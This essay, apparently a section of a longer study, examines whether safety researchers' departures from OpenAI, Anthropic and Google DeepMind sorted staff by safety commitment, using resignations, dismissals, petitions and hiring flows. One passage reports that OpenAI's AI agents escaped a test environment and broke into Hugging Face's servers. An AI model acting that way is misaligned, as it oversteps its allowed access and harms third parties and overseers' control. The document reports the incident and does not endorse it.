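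Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe years of quarrels about power and credit as well as safety. In 2017 OpenAI fired 10% to 20% of its 60 staff, which Amodei considered needlessly cruel. One of the people it fired later co-founded Anthropic. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wouldn't be in charge, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman himself. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project and felt that Altman gave him too little credit for his contributions. In 2020 Altman accused him and Daniela of encouraging colleagues to complain to the board, which they denied.

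When Altman visited Amodei late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei gave two conditions. He would have to report directly to the board, and he couldn't work with Brockman. Neither condition mentions safety, but the first fits a dispute over safety as well as it fits a struggle for power, because someone who wants a lab to handle safety studies and releases differently needs the authority to change them. The second looks more personal, though Amodei and Brockman's feud was also partly about substantive issues. In 2017 Brockman had suggested selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work humans do, to governments including those of Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

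The best evidence for a dispute of principle is a long memo that Amodei wrote in his final weeks at OpenAI. In it, he distinguished "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good companies", which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He put OpenAI in the first category and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He wrote this before Anthropic had a brand to protect, but he was already leaving and may have wanted to justify his decision.

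A press report that Matuschak quotes traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei denies that the group left because of the Microsoft deal or because it disliked commercialisation. He points out that he helped to commercialise GPT-3, and says the disagreement was about how to do such things. His account is consistent with the memo if he objected to the amount of commercial work rather than to all of it, but commercialisation was clearly part of the argument.

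The Amodeis probably left out of both principle and personal distrust. There is much less evidence about the people who followed them. Some may have shared the Amodeis' views on safety, and others may have wanted to keep working with the colleagues who had built GPT-3, but either motive would have led much the same people to leave.

When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited seven former OpenAI officials who said Altman wasn't trustworthy. Altman replied that he believed he was an honest businessperson (DW). Parameter reports that Molo also confronted him with Amodei's past accusations, but a lawyer repeating them doesn't add to the evidence about why Amodei left. The verdict doesn't settle why he left either. The jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*), but it was judging Musk's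 claims.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Sutskever's testimony at the same trial is more revealing because we can compare it with what he wrote when he left. In May 2024 he announced his departure, praised Altman, Brockman and Mira Murati, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, concluded that he seemed to be leaving for a personal project rather than over safety.

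Two years later Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Fortune (2026) reports that he played a major part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, then signed a letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Six months later he praised Altman in a warm farewell. His reasons for leaving may have included safety, distrust or simply having lost the fight over Altman's removal, so a polite farewell is poor evidence that someone had no complaint.

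Jan Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever and was much blunter, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo had quit in April after losing confidence in OpenAI, and William Saunders, another safety researcher, had left earlier that year.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that he was already thinking of leaving before the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats afterwards, which convinced him to leave. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By his count, OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety, and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He said they hadn't coordinated their exits but were "individually giving up", though he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record.

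Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman lists John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and seven other researchers among those who had left. According to Business Insider, Schulman said he was moving to Anthropic to focus more on AI alignment and return to hands-on technical work. The first reason is related to safety, but it isn't a complaint about OpenAI.

Miles Brundage, who led a team that worked on preparing for AGI, left OpenAI in October after more than six years. He wrote that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, and that warnings about AI are more credible from outside the industry. He planned to start or join a policy non-profit. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggests the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had been handing parts of his job to newly hired senior staff. His economics team had just gone to the new chief economist.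 Brundage said people should still work at OpenAI if they took its culture seriously, and OpenAI offered him funding and early access to models for his new work.

Suchir Balaji left that August because he had concluded that OpenAI was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did society more harm than good. Meyer's article covers both him and Brundage, and a count of people who left OpenAI "on ethical grounds" would include him. But copyright has little to do with safety commitment as defined here.

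OpenAI also fired people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* names Leopold Aschenbrenner, from the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on safety work. It cites a report by The Information that the firings followed an internal power struggle and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. The alleged leaks may have been the only reason, or the company may have treated Aschenbrenner more severely because he was an opponent's ally.

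### Two start-ups by former OpenAI leaders

Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had previously worked on AI at Apple. The founders said the company would release no products before building a safe superintelligence. This makes it the closest thing to a second split over safety, although it took very few people from OpenAI at the start. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

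Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, saying she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration", and went on to found Thinking Machines Lab. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, reports that later on the day she resigned, Altman announced the departures of Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, another research leader.

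Meyer includes Murati's exit in a series of departures that were "either explicitly or likely" connected with OpenAI's changing stance on safety. The evidence is that she often had to settle arguments between researchers who put safety first and a more commercial team. That might have worn her out, but it doesn't show which side she favoured.

Some of the people who joined Murati have since returned to OpenAI. Zoph left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told staff that Zoph had said on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him two days later. Other reports had said she fired him for unethical conduct, and Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share those concerns. According to Fortune (2026), at least two more researchers then left Thinking Machines, one of them for OpenAI. Zoph had left OpenAI and returned within about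 sixteen months, though a list of people who left OpenAI in 2024 would still include him.

### The resignations of 2026

At least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI resigned publicly in one week of February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). The article describes ethical concern as common to the resignations, though it notes that the reasons varied.

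Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned and published a two-page letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other crises at once. He also wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as The Decoder quotes him. heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* calls the warning cryptic and reports that he now wants to devote himself to poetry, which makes him one of the clearest cases of someone leaving the industry altogether.

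At OpenAI that week, a researcher quit over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate users. The company also fired a top safety executive who had opposed a planned release of AI erotica. According to KFGO, OpenAI said the executive had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called this "absolutely false".

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the last four months at Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that he accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. He was most worried about AI that can improve itself.

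Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That made his resignation a costly signal of the kind described earlier, and harder to dismiss than a speech. He still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but this is a weak reason to doubt him because he criticised both companies. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but objected that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

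Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger wrote this as a current employee. Someone who thinks the danger is severe may leave in protest, or may stay because the work seems too important to hand to others, so a decision to leave is an imperfect guide to what a person believes.

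David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October. He described his former colleagues as smart and well-meaning, but thought the company moved too quickly between launches to take enough care. He wanted AI labs to adopt the layered safeguards and slow planning of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

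### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

The Wall Street Journal had reported two days earlier, on 1 October, that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and program manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

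OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information. On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter denying that they had leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press or committed any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI responded the next day that its investigation had found all three broke clear rules. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

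The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

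OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or link the firings to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI may have seen what Korbak considered normal contact with an auditor as mishandling confidential material. By Wang's own account, her case had nothing to do with METR. The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right.

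Dismissals matter here even if the company had good grounds for them, because they remove safety staff from the parent lab just as resignations do. But the employer chooses whom to dismiss, so a dismissal reveals little about whether the person would have preferred to stay and push for change from inside.

### Splits at Google DeepMind

Senior researchers also leave together to found AI companies for reasons other than safety disputes. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and launched Ineffable Intelligence in early 2026 with $1.1 billion in seed funding. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop.

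For *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) asked three current and two former staff members about the wider run of departures. They mentioned large offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some researchers also felt that work on Google's commercial model, Gemini, was displacing open-ended science, and DeepMind had made it harder to publish. None of these reasons is a dispute over safety, but they explain the departures in general, and individual founders may have had others.

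The complaint about products crowding out research closely resembles how OpenAI's 2020 announcement described Amodei's plans. Someone who had read only that announcement would reasonably group Anthropic with the DeepMind start-ups. The case for treating it differently depends on Amodei's memo, the founders' later statements and what Hagey and Jin learned from insiders.

A move to Anthropic doesn't prove concern about safety either. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, went there from DeepMind in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Teammates who move one after another may just want to keep working together. Nolan cites an analysis by the data company Zeki of people in research and advanced engineering roles who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. It found that 25% went to Anthropic,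 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and 40% elsewhere.

### The cases by kind of departure

The table separates the founding of new labs, moves to existing labs, and individual exits. Dismissals have their own rows, whatever the person did next, because the employer made the decision.

| Kind of departure | Who left, and when | People | Reason given | Rival explanation | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
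| New lab, safety among the stated reasons | Amodei's group, OpenAI, 2020–21 | About 11 to 13 | Safety, vision, trust | Power, credit, feud with Brockman | Anthropic |
| New lab, safety motive uncertain | Sutskever and Levy, OpenAI, 2024 | 2 | A personal project (Sutskever) | Distrust of Altman, failed attempt to remove him | Safe Superintelligence |
| New lab, no safety dispute stated | Murati, OpenAI, 2024 | 1, then others | Her own exploration | Strain between safety and commercial teams | Thinking Machines Lab |
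| New lab, no safety dispute reported | Laskin and Antonoglou, DeepMind, 2024 | 2 | General discontent at DeepMind | None reported | Reflection AI |
| New lab, no safety dispute reported | Silver, DeepMind, by early 2026 | 1 | General discontent at DeepMind | None reported | Ineffable Intelligence |
| New lab, no safety dispute reported | Dean and three others, Google, 2026 | 4 | General discontent at DeepMind | None reported | Discovery Loop |
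| Move to an existing lab | Leike and Schulman, OpenAI, 2024 | 2 | Neglect of safety (Leike), focus on alignment (Schulman) | Hands-on work (Schulman) | Anthropic |
| Move to an existing lab | Jumper, Adler and Pritzel, DeepMind, 2026 | 3 | None reported | Following teammates | Anthropic |
| Return to the parent lab | Zoph, Thinking Machines, 2026 | 1 | None reported | Disputed firing | OpenAI |
| Individual exits, destinations mixed | Seven other AGI safety researchers, OpenAI, 2024 | 7 | Mostly unstated | Varied | Existing labs and elsewhere |
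| Individual exits | Kokotajlo, Saunders, Brundage and Balaji, OpenAI, 2024 | 4 | Lost confidence, limits on publishing, copyright | Reduced role (Brundage) | Forecasting (Kokotajlo), policy work (Brundage) |
| Individual exits | Sharma, Anthropic, and a researcher at OpenAI, February 2026 | 2 | Pressure on values, advertising | None reported | Poetry (Sharma) |
| Individual exits | Coxon, Anthropic, and Robinson, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | 2 | Racing, lack of care | None reported | No new employer named |
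| Dismissals | Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | 2 | Leaks (OpenAI) | Internal power struggle | Left OpenAI |
| Dismissals | A safety executive, OpenAI, February 2026 | 1 | Discrimination (OpenAI) | Her opposition to AI erotica | Left OpenAI |
| Dismissals | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | 3 | Mishandling information (OpenAI) | Safety work, contact with METR | Left OpenAI |

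Only Anthropic clearly split off over safety, and even then safety was one of several causes. Safe Superintelligence might have done so too. The founders of the other four new labs did not present their departures as safety disputes.

Leaving aside Levy and the founders of Anthropic, the table includes 24 people who left OpenAI or Anthropic and either worked on safety, said they wanted to, or objected to their company's conduct on ethical grounds. Sutskever is the only one reported to have started a new AI lab. Eight others resigned individually without a reported move to another lab, and six lost their jobs. The remaining nine are Leike, Schulman and the seven researchers Goldman lists.

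The commenter who traced the 2020–21 OpenAI leavers to Anthropic added that "a few other ex-OpenAI safety people" had joined them there. In 2020, people who wanted a more cautious lab than OpenAI may have felt they had to build one. By 2024 such people could apply to Anthropic, which may be why so few later departures produced a new lab.

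## How strongly did the departures sort people by safety commitment?

To measure the sorting properly, someone would have had to ask everyone at OpenAI, before anyone resigned, what they would give up to reduce the risks of AI, and then record who left. Nobody seems to have done this. Asking afterward is less reliable, because people's views shift after a split and those who left have reasons to remember their old views favorably. Biologists don't have this problem when they sample bees after a swarm, because the bees' genes stay the same.

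That leaves proxies: job titles, signatures, stated estimates of risk, and personal sacrifices. Most of these provide more information about the people who left than about those who stayed, which is a problem because r² depends on both groups.

### Job titles and the departures of 2024

The best-known count, which uses job titles, is Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. He was a critic of the company, but he told Goldman that he still had friends doing safety work there, so he was in a position to know. His estimate implies about 14 departures, which fits the published names: Sutskever, Leike, the eight others Goldman lists, Kokotajlo, Saunders and the two researchers OpenAI fired that spring. He may not have had exactly these people in mind.

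To calculate r², we also need the size of the company and the total number of leavers. If we assume round numbers of 1,000 staff and 100 leavers, safety staff made up 14% of the leavers and 1.8% of the stayers, which gives an r² of 0.046. If individuals had left at random, r² would average 0.001. If all 30 safety staff had been among the leavers, it would be 0.28, the maximum possible with these numbers.

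Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) reported that OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by the following September. That November, 702 employees signed a letter supporting Altman after the board removed him. Using LinkedIn and other public data, Live Data Technologies found that 41 of them had left by September 2024. An informal count, which probably missed some people, found at least 19 departures among the roughly 68 who hadn't signed. Together that is at least 60 departures, not counting an unknown number of people who joined after November and had already left.

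The table gives r² for a range of assumptions, always with 14 of 30 safety staff leaving.

| Headcount | 60 leavers | 100 leavers | 150 leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1,700 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Headcount hardly matters here, though sources disagree widely about it. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) gives 4,725 employees for 2024, nearly three times the press figure, and lists the organisation's industry as financial services. Even with 4,725 staff, 100 leavers would give an r² of only 0.06. The number of leavers, which is the figure we know least about, matters much more.

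Dismissals make a difference too. If we leave the two fired researchers out of the 1,000-person calculation altogether, r² falls from 0.046 to 0.036.

These figures measure sorting by job, but many people who care about safety don't have safety jobs. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 staff were committed to safety: the 30 safety staff and 170 engineers, managers and others. If those 170 left at the same rate as their uncommitted colleagues, r² for commitment would be about 0.006. If they left at the same rate as the safety staff, it would be about 0.37. The second case is hard to believe, since 93 of the 100 leavers would then be committed, but we can't tell from job titles alone where the true value lies between the two.

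People with safety titles may also leave for reasons unrelated to safety. In August 2026 OpenAI's head of safety and head of ethics left in the same week as its former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that people saw the wider set of exits as an overdue clear-out. A count of departing safety staff would include the heads of safety and ethics, whatever their reasons for leaving.

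### What would chance have produced?

If 100 people had left a company of 1,000 independently and at random, about three of its 30 safety staff would have been among them. The chance of 14 or more safety staff leaving would be below one in a million.

But colleagues don't leave independently. Suppose the 1,000 people work in 100 teams of ten, the safety staff fill three of those teams, and whole teams leave or stay. The expected r² rises tenfold to 0.010, and r² is at least 0.046 by chance about one time in 40. If all 30 safety staff formed a single unit, it would leave by chance one time in ten. Whether the same departures look nearly impossible or only mildly surprising therefore depends on the null model.

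A fair null model for 2024 would probably treat the departures as partly independent. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" without coordination, which favours treating them separately. But the two leaders of the Superalignment team resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Its members therefore had a shared reason to consider leaving, even if they had no strong views on safety.

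Other research groups give a rough idea of normal losses. According to the data company Zeki, 13 of the 29 people listed as authors on DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper have left (Nolan), almost the same proportion as Kokotajlo's 14 of 30 safety staff at OpenAI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* checked four papers that Miles Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors were still there in late 2024. Those losses took years, whereas the 14 safety staff left within about eight months, so the 2024 departures were more unusual for their speed than for their proportion.

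Large groups also leave together without a stated safety dispute. Before announcing her start-up in February 2025, Mira Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*), which is more people than founded Anthropic.

A null model can only help explain why the groups differ. If a team of people committed to safety leaves because they like their manager, the two companies still differ in safety commitment, and selection can act on that difference just as it would if the team had left over safety.

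### The founding of Anthropic

The same calculation for 2020–21 rests almost entirely on guesses. The only headcounts available come from Mortensen (2024), who gives 150 for 2019 and 250 for 2020 without a source. The table below uses 250 and assumes that all 11 people AI Business counted at the new company had left OpenAI. The number of safety-committed people at OpenAI is invented, so the table uses three different values for it.

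The number of people among the 11 who were committed to safety is also uncertain. The founders' own account suggests that all of them were. Job titles suggest about six: Daniela Amodei oversaw safety and policy, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell worked on policy, Chris Olah led the team studying how models work internally, Tom Henighan was on the safety staff, and Dario Amodei had once led the safety team.

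| Committed people at OpenAI | r² if all 11 leavers were committed | r² if 6 of the 11 were |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (10%) | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 50 (20%) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 100 (40%) | 0.07 | 0.004 |

Chance alone would produce an average of 0.004. If OpenAI had only 150 staff, with the same percentages committed, every figure in the table would be 1.7 times as large.

The middle row seems the most reasonable, but it is still a guess. On that row, a random group of 11 would include six or more committed people only about one time in 100, compared with about one time in four on the bottom row. But if the others left mainly because Dario Amodei did, and his circle already shared his views, the split was closer to one decision than eleven, and on the middle row a random leader would be committed one time in five.

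Even Amodei's classification is open to dispute. Commenters in the online discussion *Anthropic’s founding team* argued over whether to call him a former head of safety. He had led safety work, but from 2018 he directed OpenAI's research and led the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. One could fairly call him either OpenAI's most senior safety advocate or the person who did most to speed the company up.

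A narrower definition of a safety job reverses the result. None of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split went to Anthropic. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, left to work independently, and at least four members stayed for some time. If only those seven count as committed, the leavers were slightly less committed than the stayers, and r² is about 0.001. This definition is surely too narrow, since it excludes Olah and both Amodeis, but it is an ordinary way to count safety researchers.

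The estimates of r² for Anthropic therefore run from zero to about 0.7, the value if OpenAI had 150 staff and only 15 committed people, 11 of whom left. That range is too wide to show whether the founding sorted people by commitment, so the case that it did has to rest on what the founders wrote and did.

### Letters and petitions

Unlike most other proxies, a list of signers can cover people who stayed as well as those who left. The 2023 letter supporting Altman has the most complete list. About 6% of the people on the published list had left by September 2024, compared with at least 28% of those who weren't on it. If we treat a missing name as the trait, r² is about 0.055, which is about 40 times the chance baseline.

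It isn't clear what that trait is, though. Sutskever, Schulman and another safety researcher who later joined Anthropic all signed. Brundage was among the earliest to sign, and Obsolete's reporter spoke to a signer who changed their mind after learning more. Some of the 68 signed later, and others may have been away that weekend. People who already planned to leave also had less reason to sign. The letter measured loyalty to Altman when the company seemed about to collapse, which only partly overlaps with safety commitment.

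In July 2026 employees of several frontier AI companies published a newer petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By September it had more than 1,300 signers, according to Fortune (2026).

Two sources let us compare employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains the full list of 1,134 names, copied on 28 July. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Andrew Trask took a slightly longer list that evening and divided the number of names from each employer by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

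| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers in the copied list | 533 | 330 | 191 | 62 |
| Of these, anonymous | 128 (24%) | 58 (18%) | 67 (35%) | 11 (18%) |
| Signers as a share of staff (Trask) | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% | Not given |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. But the difference between the companies explains only about 2% of the variance in signing, because most people at both didn't sign. If only one in four supporters signed at each company, the true shares of supporters would be 39% at Anthropic and 13% at OpenAI, and the difference between the companies would explain about 9% of the variance in support.

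The figure for Google is too high if it is meant to describe Google DeepMind. Trask used DeepMind's 10,219 people as the denominator, but the list covers all of Google and includes a security chief at Google Cloud.

Signing also carried little risk. The petition requests tools for slowing down later, not a slowdown now, and a slowdown that applied to every lab would not put the signer's own employer at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it (Fortune (2026)), so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their CEO.

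The signers' comments show a wide range of views. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought that pacing AI without proper care could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

The anonymous signatures give some idea of how afraid people were to sign. Google's employees hid their names about twice as often as OpenAI's, so fear may have kept more people at Google from signing at all. But the count leaves out anyone too worried to sign even anonymously, so we can't use it to work out how many supporters stayed silent. Higher signing rates at Anthropic could mean that a larger share of people there agreed, or that the same share agreed and more of them felt safe saying so.

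An earlier letter gives a different ranking. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse Pentagon terms that could allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google has far more employees, so its higher count doesn't mean its staff were keener to sign. OpenAI's 93 signers were about 1% of its staff, compared with 3.3% for the July petition.

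The February letter challenged a deal OpenAI was making, whereas management backed the July letter. That could explain the whole difference, but the letters also dealt with different subjects, and the July one came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

People's willingness to speak out also depends on how easily their company could replace them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars who criticise their employers openly because they have leverage. A junior employee, or one whose visa depends on the job, may agree with the criticism but stay silent.

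The July list will be useful later because it records people's opinions before they leave. Coxon, Robinson and the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October had all signed it under their own names. Five well-known cases aren't enough to calculate an r², but a full list of departures since July could be. The July list also shows where some earlier leavers went. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov and Steven Bills, who all left OpenAI in 2024, signed as employees of Anthropic, so some of that year's individual exits did concentrate people at one lab.

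### Stated risk estimates and surveys

Even an estimate of catastrophe risk that sounds extreme to outsiders may not distinguish a safety-focused lab from the wider field. Hubinger's figure, above 10% within a decade, is the best-known estimate from a current Anthropic employee. When AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI (Fortune). The comparison is rough because the questions differ in wording and time span.

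A figure of 10% may not mean the same thing to everyone. Inside a lab, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

A bigger problem is that a risk estimate is a belief, so it doesn't show how committed someone is to safety, meaning what they are willing to give up for it. Of two people who both put the risk at 10%, one may conclude that nobody should build the technology and the other that their own lab should build it first.

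High concern is also common among people who stayed at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Christiano is hard to classify as a leaver or a stayer, because he left in 2021 but joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. When he joined, he warned that superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanent loss of control.

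No published survey compares risk estimates between employees who left and those who stayed, or between labs. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered a report commissioned by the US government which claimed that workers at some leading labs had significant concerns. Because these workers were still in their jobs, the report if anything weakens the idea that everyone who was worried had left.

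AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has worked with Coventry University to develop an anonymous survey of lab employees. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI promises not to compare companies. This should make people more willing to answer, but it also means the results won't show how the labs differ.

### Giving up money

A sacrifice is the most convincing proxy for safety commitment, because it matches the definition and few people would make a large one just to improve their reputation. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, risking about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

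But not everyone can make such a sacrifice. Someone who joined last month has no vested shares to lose, and someone already rich can give up $2 million without much hardship. Most people who stayed never faced the choice, so we don't know what they would have done.

Hindsight also makes leaving to found Anthropic look less risky than it was. In 2020, the founders left a successful lab for an untested one. Their shares have since made the move look like one of the best financial decisions in the industry, but the relevant evidence is what they expected at the time, which nobody recorded. By contrast, a researcher who moves to Anthropic shortly before it goes public may be giving up nothing.

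The agreement that Kokotajlo refused also makes the other proxies less reliable. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or else lose their vested equity (Obsolete). Anyone who signed had a strong reason to keep quiet, so the silence of people who left before May 2024, when the practice became public, is very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

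### Where people moved

Data on job moves between labs cover many more people than any list of resignations. In an analysis of 2023 and 2024, SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire takes its data from public LinkedIn profiles, which are self-reported and often out of date. It also uses such reports to promote its tracking platform to start-ups, so it benefits from a striking result, though not obviously from one that favours Anthropic.

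A fast-growing company will attract more people than it loses even if nobody cares about safety. Suppose everyone who leaves a lab chooses the next one simply in proportion to how many people each lab is hiring. The flow from OpenAI to Anthropic, divided by the flow back, should then equal

(Anthropic's hires ÷ its leavers) / (OpenAI's hires ÷ its leavers)

Zeki put these hires-to-leavers ratios at 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI in 2025, according to Nolan. The expected flow is therefore about 3.9 to one. The years don't match SignalFire's, and Zeki counts only research and advanced-engineering staff, but growth and low turnover could plausibly account for about half of the eight-to-one ratio. (Low turnover may itself reflect commitment, in which case this baseline removes some of the effect we are looking for.)

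The baseline for DeepMind is even less certain. Its ratio of hires to leavers fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Depending on which figure we use, the expected flow to Anthropic ranges from about 2:1 to 11:1. The upper figure would fully explain SignalFire's result.

Retention rates don't track the labs' reputations for safety either. SignalFire found that Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires after two years, but DeepMind still employed 78%. OpenAI's figure was 67%, close to Meta's 64%.

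The Zeki figures given earlier, with 25% of DeepMind's recent leavers going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, come from public information on 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Zeki, which sells this kind of intelligence, left out managers, executives and interns. DeepMind staff told Nolan that Meta was poaching people with cash-heavy offers. If money drew leavers to Meta, it could also explain why some chose Anthropic.

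DeepMind's leavers chose Anthropic 1.8 times as often as OpenAI. Zeki found that research staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022, and by Trask's headcounts Anthropic is a little over half OpenAI's size. If research staff follow the same proportions and growth approximates hiring, hiring alone would predict a ratio of about 0.8. The actual ratio was roughly twice that.

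Safety is one possible reason for that extra pull, but SignalFire mentions autonomy, flexible work and the popularity of Anthropic's Claude models among developers. DeepMind staff also mentioned the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, which applied to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to Google. Shares are a weaker explanation for SignalFire's ratio, because a public offering was still years away in 2023 and 2024.

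Unequal obstacles to leaving also affect the figures. Nolan's 2025 article reports that DeepMind held some researchers to non-compete periods of six to 12 months, and that OpenAI offered bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in equity, to keep people from joining Sutskever's company.

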